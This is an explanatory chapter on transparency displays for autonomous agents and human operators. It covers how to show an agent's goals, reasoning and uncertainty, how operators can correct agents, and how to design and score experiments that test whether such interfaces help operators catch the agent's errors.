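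Cha and colleagues point out that an icon for the top motivator does not show how the robot weighed its other goals, and suggest making that available on request. A version for a third experiment added a second panel below the first to show the logic behind the goal, the reasoning and the prediction. The soldier did not have to open this panel because it stayed on the screen, but it gave them more to look at.

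The IMPACT operator had about two minutes to compare the agent's preferred plan, A, with its alternative, B. In the first experiment's display, the agent explained its plans through text, the appearance of vehicles on a map, and pie charts whose slices showed the importance of factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The charts for the two plans were one above the other, so participants had to read them one at a time. The researchers also noticed that participants made little use of the map, which took up a lot of space.

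For the second experiment, the designers gave each plan its own map and moved most of the explanation to a separate area below, which had a text panel and four vertical scales for time, coverage, fuel endurance and general capability. Each scale had one circle for plan A and one for plan B, and the higher circle marked the better plan on that factor. The most important factor was on the left and had the widest scale. A hollow circle meant the agent was uncertain, and yellow text at the same height on the screen gave the reason. This layout suits the decision better because the operator can compare the plans on each factor without moving between charts. But the designers changed the content as well as the layout, so a difference in results between the two experiments cannot be attributed to either change alone.

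These displays use the same visual features to mean different things. A faint vehicle is poorly equipped in Kilgore and Voshell's design, but in the second IMPACT display its capabilities or timing are uncertain. A large icon means an early arrival in Kilgore and Voshell's design and a fast vehicle in that IMPACT display, so a fast vehicle far from the target could be small in one and large in the other. High circles are good in IMPACT, but tall bars are bad in the Western Australian task. Chen and colleagues list "more opacity" as a way to show uncertainty, but the Army's designers later did the reverse. An operator who moves between systems could easily misread them, so each project needs one set of conventions and a legend.

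The following table collects formats from these projects by SAT level.

| Level | Information | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposed route | Dashed line on the map that becomes solid when the operator confirms it |
| 1 | Fuel, speed, altitude | Gauge marked with the normal range and the limits |
| 2 | Reasons for choosing a vehicle | Icon size for arrival time, opacity for sensor fitness |
| 2 | Priorities | Taller rows or wider scales for more important criteria |
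| 2 | Conditions in the calculation | Symbol and value above the bar that they change |
| 3 | Fuel left after the plan | Block array with a reserve line |
| 3 | Arrival compared with a deadline | Timeline with the acceptable window marked |
| 3 | Uncertain path or outcome | Wide margin around the path; hollow or faint symbols |

### Showing uncertainty

Chen and colleagues admit that the literature is "anything but clear" about the best way to represent uncertainty, but they make four recommendations:

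- Consider ranges or confidence limits instead of bare probabilities.
- Use graphics instead of numbers for comparing how uncertain things are.
- In military settings, present outcomes as the chance of success instead of the chance of failure.
- Train users to interpret predictions, especially extreme values.

The case against bare probabilities is that people misread them, particularly near 0 and 1. A rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. In a study of bets on basketball games, people made worse choices with numerical probabilities than with verbal descriptions. Stating probabilities as frequencies, such as "5 in 100", improved people's reasoning in some experiments but did not eliminate their errors in others.

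A range also lets the operator compare the forecast with a threshold. The drone's forecast of 27 to 34 minutes lies entirely below the 40-minute tipping point, so the uncertainty about wind cannot change the choice. The operator could not learn this from "90% confident". But a range covers only the uncertainty the agent accounts for. With the rain, which the forecast leaves out, the drone would take 50 minutes, far outside the range.

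The evidence for showing uncertainty graphically is fairly good, with some exceptions. Cha and colleagues describe an experiment in which people identified icons as hostile or friendly. The icons were blurred, with more blur for more uncertainty, and people did better when the icons had no probabilities attached. In a study of threat identification, people needed fewer attempts to identify a target when the display showed uncertainty about its position and the sensor data. But graphics did not reduce people's tendency to give losses too much weight.

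*The Effect of Information Analysis Automation Display Content on Human Judgment Performance* (Bass, Baumgart and Shepley, 2013), the air traffic study described earlier, helps explain what a graphic should contain. Its 32 participants judged how likely two aircraft were to come into conflict, using the same noisy sensor data as the automation. Seeing the automation's estimate improved everyone's judgments. Participants who also saw how much the sensor data varied did better than those who saw only the estimate. The projected paths may have added little because the automation drew them from the same noisy speeds and headings. Participants could use the variability, but not the projected paths, to judge how far to trust the estimate.

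Training may be the weakest of the four recommendations. Chen and colleagues themselves report that errors about probability persist and that even well-educated people resist the correct answers. Changing "0.99" to "1 failure in 100" is easier than training every user, although it may not be enough either.

### Should displays emphasise success?

The recommendation to describe outcomes in terms of success draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. People tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss, but take the safe option when they see the same choices as gains. Describing outcomes as successes therefore biases operators toward caution, which is sometimes the wrong choice. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that people give too little weight to possible negative outcomes, and a display that leaves out failure could make this worse.

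Rewording a criterion could also easily lead an operator in a hurry to read the comparison backwards. In the quarry example, the chance that someone notices the vehicle is 55% for the drone and 45% for the rover. If the display instead gives the chance of going unnoticed, the figures become 45% for the drone and 55% for the rover. Higher is then better for this criterion, while lower is still better for travel time and fuel.

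Framing may also matter less in real missions than in the simple choices psychologists usually study. *Systematic analysis of framing bias in missile defense* (2007) argues that biases in simple choices cannot be assumed to carry over to complex tasks, where the design of the graphics influences judgment more. The graphics can introduce their own bias. *Let's Gamble*, by Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley, used a large-scale gambling game to study how charts affect decisions about risk. According to its subtitle, a poor visualization "can elicit risky behavior". A safer approach is to state both outcomes, for example "Out of 100 trips, someone notices the drone on 55 and nobody does on 45", and to check whether operators choose differently when the wording or chart changes.

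### Recent research on uncertainty displays

Designers can also state how confident the agent is in its advice as a whole. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 131 participants. About half saw each recommendation labelled "somewhat confident" or "highly confident", and were told in training that these meant 60% and 90%. The labels were accurate, but participants who had them used the advice no better overall than those who did not. They were more willing to agree with advice labelled "highly confident", whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 91% of the correct advice with that label, against 87% with "somewhat confident", but rejected only 64% of the wrong advice, against 74%.

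This makes sense, because a 60% label is hard to act on. With two vehicles to choose from, following advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than picking the other vehicle. The label can prompt the operator to check the advice, but the operator should overrule it only after finding a fault. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pilots saw a graph of an aid's changing confidence. They showed less automation bias, but many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

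In a more encouraging study by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI system. Confidence scores that matched the system's real accuracy improved decision accuracy by 20%. So the value of a score seems to depend on the task. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may rely on such cues more when they have another task to do and less time to check the advice.

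*Shades of Uncertainty* (2026) compared two ways of showing uncertainty in AI predictions about Alzheimer's disease, using 37 members of the public and 10 experts. One display marked uncertainty only as present or absent, and the other used colour saturation to show how much there was. The graded display helped people recognise the model's limitations and made it seem more reliable, while the simple one increased their confidence in the moment. The graded display therefore seems better for an operator who has to catch errors, although the study did not involve split-second decisions. *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations* notes a similar conflict in earlier research. Some studies found that people trusted simple displays with one clear pattern more, while others found that showing uncertainty led to better-calibrated trust. Designers who choose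 the display that users say they trust most may therefore choose the one that leaves out the most information.

Researchers also distinguish between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) use this distinction to study how people rely on AI advice. The distinction could help an operator because the two kinds call for different responses. The operator can allow a margin if gusty wind makes the drone's arrival time vary, but needs a second opinion if the agent has little experience of flying near quarries.

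### Faults to look for before a trial

A reviewer can find some faults from screenshots alone, such as a timestamp with no stated consequence, like the "1 hour" in RoboLeader's fog warning. The reviewer can ask what an operator should do differently if the report is five minutes old instead. If the answer is hard to state briefly, the designer can show how reliable the information still is. Chen and colleagues describe a display that marked each source's reliability in green, yellow or red, based partly on the source's age. When the task was demanding, performance dropped less for people who had this information than for people who did not.

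Composite icons can be too similar to tell apart. Chen and colleagues discuss DICON, an icon that used panels, colours and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about trust. They warn that users would have to memorise too many combinations and that two icons might differ in only one small detail. If each of the five parts had just three states, there would be 243 versions. The reviewer should compare pairs of icons that call for different actions, viewing them side by side at the size the operator will see.

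Menus are a problem when the operator has to remember what was in them. The reviewer can check for this by counting, for each decision, the values that disappear before the operator has finished using them. If the quarry display kept each vehicle's scores in a pop-up window, the operator would have to memorise the drone's travel time, discoverability and fuel before opening the rover's window.

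## Letting the operator question and correct the agent

An operator who notices that the quarry agent has missed the rain can send the rover instead of the drone. But with a one-way display, the operator can't tell the agent about the rain, so the agent will probably make the same mistake when it plans the next search. The 2014 SAT model has this gap because it covers only what the agent conveys to the operator. The operator also can't correct an agent that plans around a constraint the operator knows is irrelevant. The operator can see the problem on the display, but has to accept the worse plan or work out a better one by hand.

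Chen's group revised the model in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, calling the new version the dynamic SAT model, partly because they expected agents to become more like teammates than tools. Another reason, given by Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, is that earlier experiments on the SAT model used static decisions, with each trial independent of the one before, whereas real missions change while the agent and operator work on them.

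### How the dynamic model works

The dynamic model treats the three levels (goals and actions, reasoning, and projections) as connected parts of the agent's decision-making. Choosing a plan affects the agent's reasoning and projections (feed-forward), and the results of acting on the plan affect the agent's later reasoning and goals (feedback). The 2018 paper illustrates this with an imaginary autonomous vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign.

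| Link | What happens to the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Goals and actions → reasoning | It chooses to visit the tree first, so it considers the constraints and affordances on the way there. |
| Goals and actions → projections | It predicts that it will reach the tree and, for now, not the sign. |
| Reasoning → projections | It meets an obstruction and changes its prediction to allow for it. |
| Projections → reasoning | After reaching the tree, it uses its earlier predictions and what it has learned to decide that it should avoid the obstruction. |
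| Reasoning → goals and actions | It picks a route to the sign that goes around the obstruction. |
| Projections → goals and actions | It gets stuck in mud, notices that this doesn't match its prediction, and makes getting out its new goal. |

The new goal starts the cycle again, with new constraints and predictions, so an interface has to update all three kinds of information together. If it showed the goal "get out of the mud" beside an old forecast that the agent would reach the sign in four minutes, the operator couldn't tell which to believe.

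Mud and obstructions affect the agent from outside, but the human has what the paper calls a "privileged loop" into its decisions and can intervene in any of the three parts. An operator could change the vehicle's goals by telling it to visit the sign first. They could change its reasoning by asking why it is taking a long route and explaining that the obstruction has gone. They could change its projections by warning it about the mud before it sets off.

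Barnes and colleagues describe two ways to use this loop. Suppose a ground robot on its way to watch a bridge falls behind schedule just as the job becomes more urgent. The operator can give timeliness more weight and see what new plan the agent produces, or propose sending an unmanned aircraft and have the agent work out the consequences.

In the quarry example, the drone leads the rover by 42 to 46, with lower totals being better. If secrecy becomes more important, the operator might raise the weight of discoverability from 40 to 60 percent and lower that of travel time from 40 to 20. The drone's total becomes 6 + 33 + 8 = 47 and the rover's 9 + 27 + 10 = 46, so the agent now recommends the rover. The operator could have sent the rover without changing the weights, but the agent would have kept using the old priorities for every later recommendation.

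Recalculated totals also show whether the agent applied the correction properly. If the operator enters the 20-minute rain delay under the original weights and the drone's total comes out at 44 instead of 50, the agent has added too little for the delay.

The dynamic model does not specify how long a correction should last. A change of priorities for one search should probably expire when the search ends, while a correction about rain should apply to every vehicle that crosses the area until the weather clears. The interface should let the operator choose when a correction expires, or at least show when it will.

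### What the agent shows about the human

In two-way (or bidirectional) transparency, the human can correct the agent, and the agent also displays its understanding of the human's task, the tasks they share, and who is responsible for what. Suppose the quarry operator thinks the agent is watching the access road, but the agent has assigned that job to the operator. Nobody is watching the road, and an accurate account of the agent's own plans might not reveal this. A line such as "Access road: operator watching" would show the operator the misunderstanding.

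In 2013, a year before the SAT model appeared, Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory published a framework that separated what a robot conveys about itself from what it conveys about its understanding of the human. The first category covers the robot's purpose, task, analysis and environment, and overlaps heavily with the SAT levels. The second covers the division of labour and the human's state, such as stress or fatigue. The dynamic SAT model adopts Lyons's point about the division of labour but focuses on the human's goals and reasoning, with much less on stress or fatigue. In a follow-up paper, Lyons and Havig proposed ways to give people and machines shared awareness and shared intent.

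Lyons's categories cover what a robot should display, but a robot could display all of it and still ignore the operator's reply. Coactive design, a method for building robots that work closely with people, addresses this problem directly. It starts with how the human and the robot depend on each other. IHMC (2017), the Florida research institute behind much of this work, distinguishes between required and opportunistic dependencies. If the drone can't launch without the operator's approval, the dependency is required. If the operator happens to have a camera view of the weather, the dependency is opportunistic, because the agent could plan without that view but would plan better with it.

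Each dependency produces requirements of three kinds:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge.
- **Predictability:** each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does.

The original SAT levels support observability and predictability, and the privileged loop adds directability. A designer can use the triad as a quick check on the rain problem by asking whether the operator can see that the rain is missing, foresee that the agent will send the drone anyway, and intervene. The requirements also apply in the other direction. If the operator reroutes the drone by hand, the agent needs that information, or its next plan will start from the wrong place.

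### Two experiments with a searching robot

Holder, Huang and colleagues note in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that far fewer studies have looked at information going from users to agents than from agents to users. Two experiments from Chen's research group come closest to testing the dynamic model.

In *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019), 40 people worked with a simulated robot that was searching a building. The participants watched the street outside and clicked a button to classify each person or vehicle that mattered. Each scenario had 28 of these events. On a second screen, a panel of icons showed the robot's goal, reasoning and projected outcome. In half the scenarios, another panel showed what the robot believed about the participant's goal, reasoning and outcome. In half, the robot asked at each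 event whether the participant's current priority was the flow of information or the robot's safety. Each participant completed all four combinations of these two features.

The average numbers of correct classifications, out of 28, were:

| | Robot asks nothing | Robot asks questions |
|---|---|---|
| Panel about the robot only | 27.30 | 26.28 |
| Panels about the robot and the human | 26.58 | 26.70 |

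Overall, participants got slightly fewer events right when the robot asked questions (26.49 against 26.94) and missed more altogether (1.15 against 0.84). As the table shows, the drop came from the scenarios without the second panel, where participants got about one fewer event in 28 right when the robot asked questions. Participants rated the questioning robot as more likeable, animate and intelligent, but the questions had no significant effect on their trust, workload ratings or situation awareness.

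The panel about the human made no significant difference by itself to any of these measures. Participants answered about 77% of comprehension questions correctly with the panel and 72% without it, which could be a real benefit or chance (p = 0.07). They had little reason to look at the panel, because they already knew what they were doing and Lakhmani had designed the robot never to misread them, so there was never a mistake to correct. *Exploring the Effect of Communication Patterns and Transparency on Performance* (Lakhmani, Wright and colleagues, 2019) appears to report the same experiment, so it should not count as a second result.

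In the other experiment, the robot did make mistakes. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) gave 32 people a similar task. Whenever someone entered the area, the robot asked the participant whether it had correctly identified the person and what they were doing. A participant who answered "no" chose from three alternatives, one of which was always right. The exchange ended there for one group, while for the other the robot then reviewed the answer and said whether it agreed.

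Giving the robot the last word seems to have distracted people from the street. In the busier scenario, that group took an average of 6.0 seconds to identify dangerous people, compared with 4.0 seconds for the other group. They also correctly identified fewer of the people in the area (59% compared with 73%), although that difference was not statistically significant. The groups did not differ in trust or situation awareness. The experiment was too small to detect most of the effects the researchers were looking for, so they interpreted many of the results by effect size rather than statistical significance.

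The earlier evidence for the benefits of two-way over one-way communication is weaker than Wright and colleagues claim. They cite the 2018 paper, which proposed two-way communication without testing it, and work by Lakhmani's group, in which participants liked the questioning robot better but did their own job slightly worse. Wright's experiment can't show which is better either, because both groups had two-way communication.

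The direct evidence from these experiments is therefore very limited. They involved 72 people, recruited through one university, in simulations where participants' answers never changed what happened next. Neither experiment tested whether a team makes better decisions when the operator can correct the agent's plan, which is the main benefit expected from the dynamic model.

### Does dialogue cure information overload?

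The 2018 paper suggests that two-way communication could preserve the benefits of transparency without giving the operator too much information. The operator would tell the agent what they need, and the agent would tailor its reasoning to those needs. The paper presents this as a proposal ("We posit"), and none of its experiments tests it.

Their evidence that overload was a problem is also weak. It comes from RoboLeader, the convoy agent whose operators did worse when its fog warnings included the age of the report. One extra item is hardly an overload, and if operators did worse because that item was ambiguous, a clearer message would fix the problem without any dialogue.

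The paper also cites a 1997 study of flight planning by Smith, McCoy and Layton. When a decision aid made a poor recommendation, 36% of the participants who saw it before exploring the problem themselves chose it. The authors think a reciprocal relationship between human and agent could reduce this bias. But the study points to the simpler remedy of letting operators explore the problem before they see the agent's answer.

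There is a reasonable case for letting operators ask for details, since a short display takes less time to read than a full one, but this approach depends on the operator knowing when to ask. Wright and colleagues describe a 2003 study in which people guided a robot through a congested area and each side could question the other. Most people answered the robot's questions, but nobody asked it anything. They said they could tell how it was doing from its performance. An operator who feels the same way about the quarry agent will not ask which weather conditions it counted.

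Dialogue also adds information to process, because someone has to read and answer each question. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) notes that too much communication can degrade performance, and proposes a method for a robot to decide whether and when to communicate. A fair test of the overload claim would compare a full display, a short display, and a short display that operators can question. If the claim is right, operators who can question the short display should catch as many of the agent's errors as those with the full display, in less time.

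### What two-way communication costs

Exchanges with the agent also take up the operator's attention, but the workload questionnaires in both experiments largely failed to detect this. Lakhmani's participants missed more events without reporting more work. In Wright's experiment, participants whose robot had the last word blinked for longer, which the researchers took as a sign of higher mental workload, but these participants didn't rate their workload any higher. The researchers suspect that the robot's feedback made them feel more competent. Lakhmani suggests letting people answer aloud or putting the question closer to where they are looking, but tested neither.

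The agent must also understand the correction. The 2018 paper considers adding a chat box to the IMPACT planner and concludes that it would require either extensive operator training or an agent that is very good at interpreting ordinary language. Barnes and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a robot told to "put a glass of water down", which has to work out that the speaker doesn't want the glass dropped or left on the floor. One compromise is Controlled English, a restricted language for a particular field, which is easier to process but may fail when something new comes up. Language models have since made ordinary sentences much easier to interpret, but the agent still has to connect "it's pouring over there" to the right stretch of the drone's route and the right number of minutes.

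Ordinary controls avoid much of this difficulty for corrections that a designer can foresee. The IMPACT interface, developed for trained military personnel, already lets operators revise the constraints behind a plan and ask for more of its rationale. In the quarry display, the operator could set the weights with sliders and directly edit the empty weather cell on the drone's route. Free text could be reserved for anything the designer didn't anticipate.

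Operators will sometimes be wrong too, for instance by removing a constraint because of an old intelligence report. Barnes and colleagues call the human the "senior partner", which gives the human the final decision but leaves open how the agent should object. Holder and colleagues want more research on how the human and agent can explain their reasons to each other when they disagree. Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, also find that the SAT model does not go as far as supporting negotiation. They propose, but have not tested, "Goal Terrain", a shared map of the team's goals, resources and constraints that shows where events have departed from the plan and compares ways to repair it. In their example, a drone can search for a remote detonator or watch for an ambush, but not both, and the display would show the trade-off.

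Until there is better evidence, a sensible compromise is for the agent to show what a correction would change before acting on it, and to object only when the consequences are serious. The operator can then catch a mistake without reading a reply to every correction.

Finally, an agent can only display what it believes about the human if it collects information about them. It can infer some of this from their actions or ask them directly, but Holder and colleagues also mention real-time physiological sensing to help agents detect people's limits. Blinks and pupil size are indirect evidence of workload, so an agent might mistake concentration for overload and take over a task at the wrong moment. Operators may also object to a system that records their stress, especially if their employer can see the data. If an interface uses such readings, it should show the operator what the agent has concluded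 from them and let the operator correct it.

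## How to test whether a transparent interface works

The quarry display now lists the conditions the agent considered, with their effects, and lets the operator add the rain that the agent missed. The case for these features depends on guesses about what a busy operator will notice. A designer can test these guesses by giving people two versions of the display and an agent that is sometimes wrong, then tallying their decisions.

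### Setting up the comparison

The tester should settle the operator's role first, because it determines what can be measured. Van de Merwe and colleagues found three roles in the 17 experiments they reviewed. Participants responded to an agent's proposals in six experiments, supervised an agent and stepped in when necessary in five, and only monitored it in six. The quarry operator responds to proposals, so the tester can score each decision as right or wrong. If the operator supervises, the tester can time how long a fault goes unnoticed and check whether the operator fixes it. People who only monitor make no decisions about the agent, and only one of the six monitoring experiments measured operator performance. Participants should have the same role in the test that operators will have with the finished interface.

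The versions should then differ only in transparency. In the Western Australian vehicle task, the map, alerts and recommendation were the same in every version, and only the panels explaining the advice changed. Tatasciore and colleagues also built three sets of 50 missions of similar difficulty and rotated them among the versions so that no version had easier missions.

A transparent interface can easily differ from the version it is compared with in more than transparency. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 Army aviators performed four cockpit-like tasks at once while an automated system offered to take over some of the tasks or took them over without asking. The transparent version added a panel showing the aviator's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act. But the panel also gave aviators some say in how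 the system made its decisions, so any difference in performance could come from the extra information or the extra control.

The agent has to be wrong some of the time during the test. If it is always right, the interface that persuades people to accept everything will win. The tester has to decide how often the agent fails and how many failures each participant sees. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave participants eight missions with each version of the display, and the agent was wrong on three of the eight. An operator whose real agent fails once in 200 recommendations will be much less alert than someone who has just watched it fail three times in eight. With only three failures, a participant can only score 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent at catching them.

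Even with many trials, an experiment can measure the rejection of wrong advice imprecisely if few of the agent's recommendations are wrong. Suppose the agent gives 80 correct and 20 wrong recommendations, and an operator's true rates are 90 percent for accepting correct advice and 60 percent for rejecting wrong advice. Chance alone will typically move the measured acceptance rate by about 3 percentage points and the measured rejection rate by about 11. The experiment can therefore easily detect that people accept more correct advice but miss a real change in how much wrong advice they reject.

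The task also has to leave participants room to improve. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants used an automated aid to work out which ship was hostile and what it was doing, and seeing the aid's reasoning did not make them more accurate. One explanation the paper offers is that people who picked the right ship also named the right behaviour 93% of the time, so the extra information could not help much. A short pilot without any agent would show how well people do the task alone.

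Participants then need enough practice to use the display as a working operator would. In their first experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave people a 25-minute presentation, 20 missions without the agent, and another 20 minutes of training on the agent itself. Even that was not quite enough, because in the second experiment the fuller display made no difference in the first block of missions but did in the last. A shorter study would have missed this difference. Vogl and colleagues instead required aviators to score at least 60% on every task before the experiment began. Requiring a minimum score seems better than fixing the amount of practice, since some people learn faster than others.

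If each participant uses every version, differences between people cancel out and the study needs fewer participants. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that 73 participants would give them a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had seen before. But skill gained on one version carries over to the next, so the order has to vary between participants. Keeping each version in its own block is also safer. The first experiment mixed the two displays at random, and the researchers suspect this kept people from settling into a routine for reading the fuller one.

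### The standard design and its flaw

Experiments based on the SAT model usually compare a display that shows Level 1 with one that shows Levels 1 and 2 and one that shows all three. Some add a fourth version that also shows uncertainty. Mercado and colleagues tested three levels of transparency in this way, and Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) added information to the display in steps for a similar base-defence task. All 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues compared displays that showed progressively more information.

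In such a series, each step adds a new kind of information and also makes the display fuller. If operators do better with Levels 1 and 2 than with Level 1 alone, the reasoning may have helped them, but they may also have looked longer at a busier screen or found the agent more convincing because it showed more. Operators also never see the projections without the reasoning, so the series can't show whether the projections would help without it.

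Suppose operators catch 10 of 20 wrong recommendations with Level 1, 14 with Levels 1 and 2, and 14 with all three (invented numbers). Reasoning appears to help, and projections appear to add nothing when reasoning is already shown. A grid of the versions shows that none gave operators projections without reasoning.

| | Without projections | With projections |
|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | Level 1: 10 caught | Levels 1 and 3: not tested |
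| **With reasoning** | Levels 1 and 2: 14 caught | Levels 1, 2 and 3: 14 caught |

If the empty cell were 10, projections would be useless for catching errors. If it were 14, either kind of information would be enough on its own, and the designer could keep whichever was quicker to read. The standard design cannot distinguish these cases because it produces the same three numbers in both.

Testing all four versions fixes this. The most informative comparison is between the version with Levels 1 and 2 and the version with Levels 1 and 3, as long as the two displays have about the same number of items and take about as long to read. For the quarry, the first would list the conditions and their effects, and the second would give the range of arrival times and the 40-minute tipping point. A fifth version could add the same amount of useless material to Level 1, such as the drone's altitude and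 the rover's top speed. If operators also improved with this version, the benefit would come from the fuller screen.

The same experiment could test the 2014 report's suggestion that Levels 1 and 3 are enough when time is short, by allowing 30 seconds in half the missions and only five in the other half. However, every extra version needs its own set of wrong recommendations.

Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested the levels separately. They recruited 180 people online to play a game in which they shot down missiles heading for cities, sometimes with an aiming agent that made the right decision 80% of the time. Each of six groups of 30 had a different visual aid, two for each level.

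The two Level 1 aids gave quite different results. One numbered the missiles in order of priority, and the other marked threats with red triangles and harmless missiles with green shapes. When people played without the aiming agent, the numbers raised the proportion of their hits that were real threats by about 5 percentage points compared with playing unaided, while the coloured shapes lowered it by about 1 point. A single display therefore can't represent a whole level, and a good experiment needs at least two displays for each level.

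Some of the study's level assignments are also debatable. It assigned the missiles' paths to Level 2, although a path shows where a missile will land, and it assigned a graph of the team's performance so far to Level 3.

### Scoring the operator's decisions

The scoring categories come from Chen and colleagues. The results below are invented and describe an operator who receives 100 recommendations with each version of the quarry display, 80 right and 20 wrong.

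| Outcome | Advice | Operator | Signal detection term | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper use | Right | Accepts | Hit | 70 | 74 |
| Disuse | Right | Overrides | Miss | 10 | 6 |
| Proper disuse | Wrong | Overrides | Correct rejection | 12 | 12 |
| Misuse | Wrong | Accepts | False alarm | 8 | 8 |

Chen and colleagues' fifth outcome, replacing one wrong plan with another, can't happen when there are only two vehicles and one is right. With more options, the tester should record separately whether the operator rejected the advice and whether the replacement was good, because an interface may help operators reject wrong advice without helping them choose a good replacement.

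Overall accuracy is 82% with low transparency (70 + 12) and 86% with high transparency (74 + 12). The whole gain comes from accepting four more correct recommendations, while the operator catches the same number of the agent's mistakes in both conditions. Someone who accepted every recommendation without checking it would score 80%.

Signal detection theory separates how well operators tell good advice from bad (sensitivity, or d′) from how inclined they are to agree (bias, or c). It assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is, and that the operator accepts when the impression is strong enough. Correct advice makes a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and bias is how strict the operator's cut-off is:

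d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. An operator who cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting advice.

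With low transparency, the hit rate is 70/80, or 87.5%, and the false alarm rate is 8/20, or 40%. Their z values are 1.15 and −0.25, so d′ ≈ 1.40 and c ≈ −0.45. With high transparency, the hit rate rises to 92.5%, which has a z value of 1.44, and the false alarm rate stays at 40%. That gives d′ ≈ 1.69 and c ≈ −0.59. Sensitivity and the bias towards agreement have both increased, although the operator catches no more errors.

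Two more invented displays show why a tester needs all of these figures.

| Display | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 70 | 12 | 82% | 1.40 | −0.45 |
| High transparency | 74 | 12 | 86% | 1.69 | −0.59 |
| Persuasive | 75 | 9 | 84% | 1.41 | −0.83 |
| Error-revealing | 70 | 16 | 86% | 1.99 | −0.15 |

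Operators are more accurate with the persuasive display than with low transparency, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad and accept wrong advice three more times. With the error-revealing display, they are as accurate as with high transparency but accept wrong advice half as often, four times instead of eight. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much damage as rejecting correct advice, the total damage is 86 with the high-transparency display (6 + 8 × 10) and 50 with the error-revealing one (10 + 4 × 10).

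Whether an operator agrees with the agent too readily depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, so the tester has to decide that before looking at the results. For an agent that is right 80% of the time and an operator with a d′ of 1.40, the best c is about −0.99 if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. That is a stronger leaning towards agreement than anyone in the table shows. If accepting wrong advice is four times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the best c is 0.

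The formulas also don't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Tatasciore and colleagues replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of recommendations of that kind. This common correction can inflate d′ when the agent is right more often than wrong. For example, if 80 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong, an operator who accepts all 100 gets adjusted rates of 79.5/80 and 19.5/20. This gives a d′ of about 0.54, even though the operator has shown no ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Evaluators should always report the raw counts beside d′.

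Acceptance counts don't show how the operator reached each decision. Chen and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is following the agent's suggestions, from reliance, which in their usage is higher when the operator consults fewer other sources. One operator may check the map before accepting the agent's suggestion about the drone, while another accepts it at once. Their scores will be identical until the agent misses rain that the map shows. Researchers can tell the two operators apart by logging which panels they open or where they look.

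### Measuring awareness

Testers can tell whether an interface helps from the decisions people make with it, and other measures may show why. Endsley developed the best-known test of situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screen, and asks about the situation at that moment. Vogl and colleagues asked aviators which lights were on (perception), which tasks had been under automatic control in the last round (comprehension), and how many seconds remained until the next workload question (projection). The software then compared the answers with the facts.

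SAGAT interrupts the task and needs a simulation that can be paused. The choice of questions can also favor the transparent version. If the tester asks how much fuel the agent expects the drone to use, and only the transparent version displays that figure, people using it will do better because they can read the number, even if they don't realize the agent is wrong. "Which route is it raining on?" is fairer because everyone can find the answer on the map. "Has the agent allowed for the rain?" comes closer to testing what the display is for, although it may prompt people to start checking.

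The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is quicker. After the task, operators rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had to spare, and how well they understood the situation. The usual score adds the ratings for understanding and spare attention, then subtracts the rating for demand, so it can rise because the task felt easier even if the operator knows no more than before. People also can't report what they failed to notice, so the officers of the *Royal Majesty* would presumably have rated their understanding highly until the ship ran aground.

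Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) used both measures in *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, a study of helicopter crews who also directed drones. The agent helped crews plan missions and manage the aircraft's systems, and it stepped in according to their workload. The transparent version added symbols for the events that justified an intervention, the projected outcomes and the uncertainties. SAGAT showed better awareness with these symbols but SART showed no difference, according to van de Merwe and colleagues, so the researchers would have missed the improvement if they had used SART alone.

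Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than awareness itself, which would explain the result. The aviators in the study by Vogl and colleagues showed a similar split. Their SAGAT scores for comprehension and projection differed between the transparent and opaque displays, but none of their SART ratings did. (On several measures, the averages in that study's table point the opposite way from its text, so it is a better guide to which measures respond than to which display is better.)

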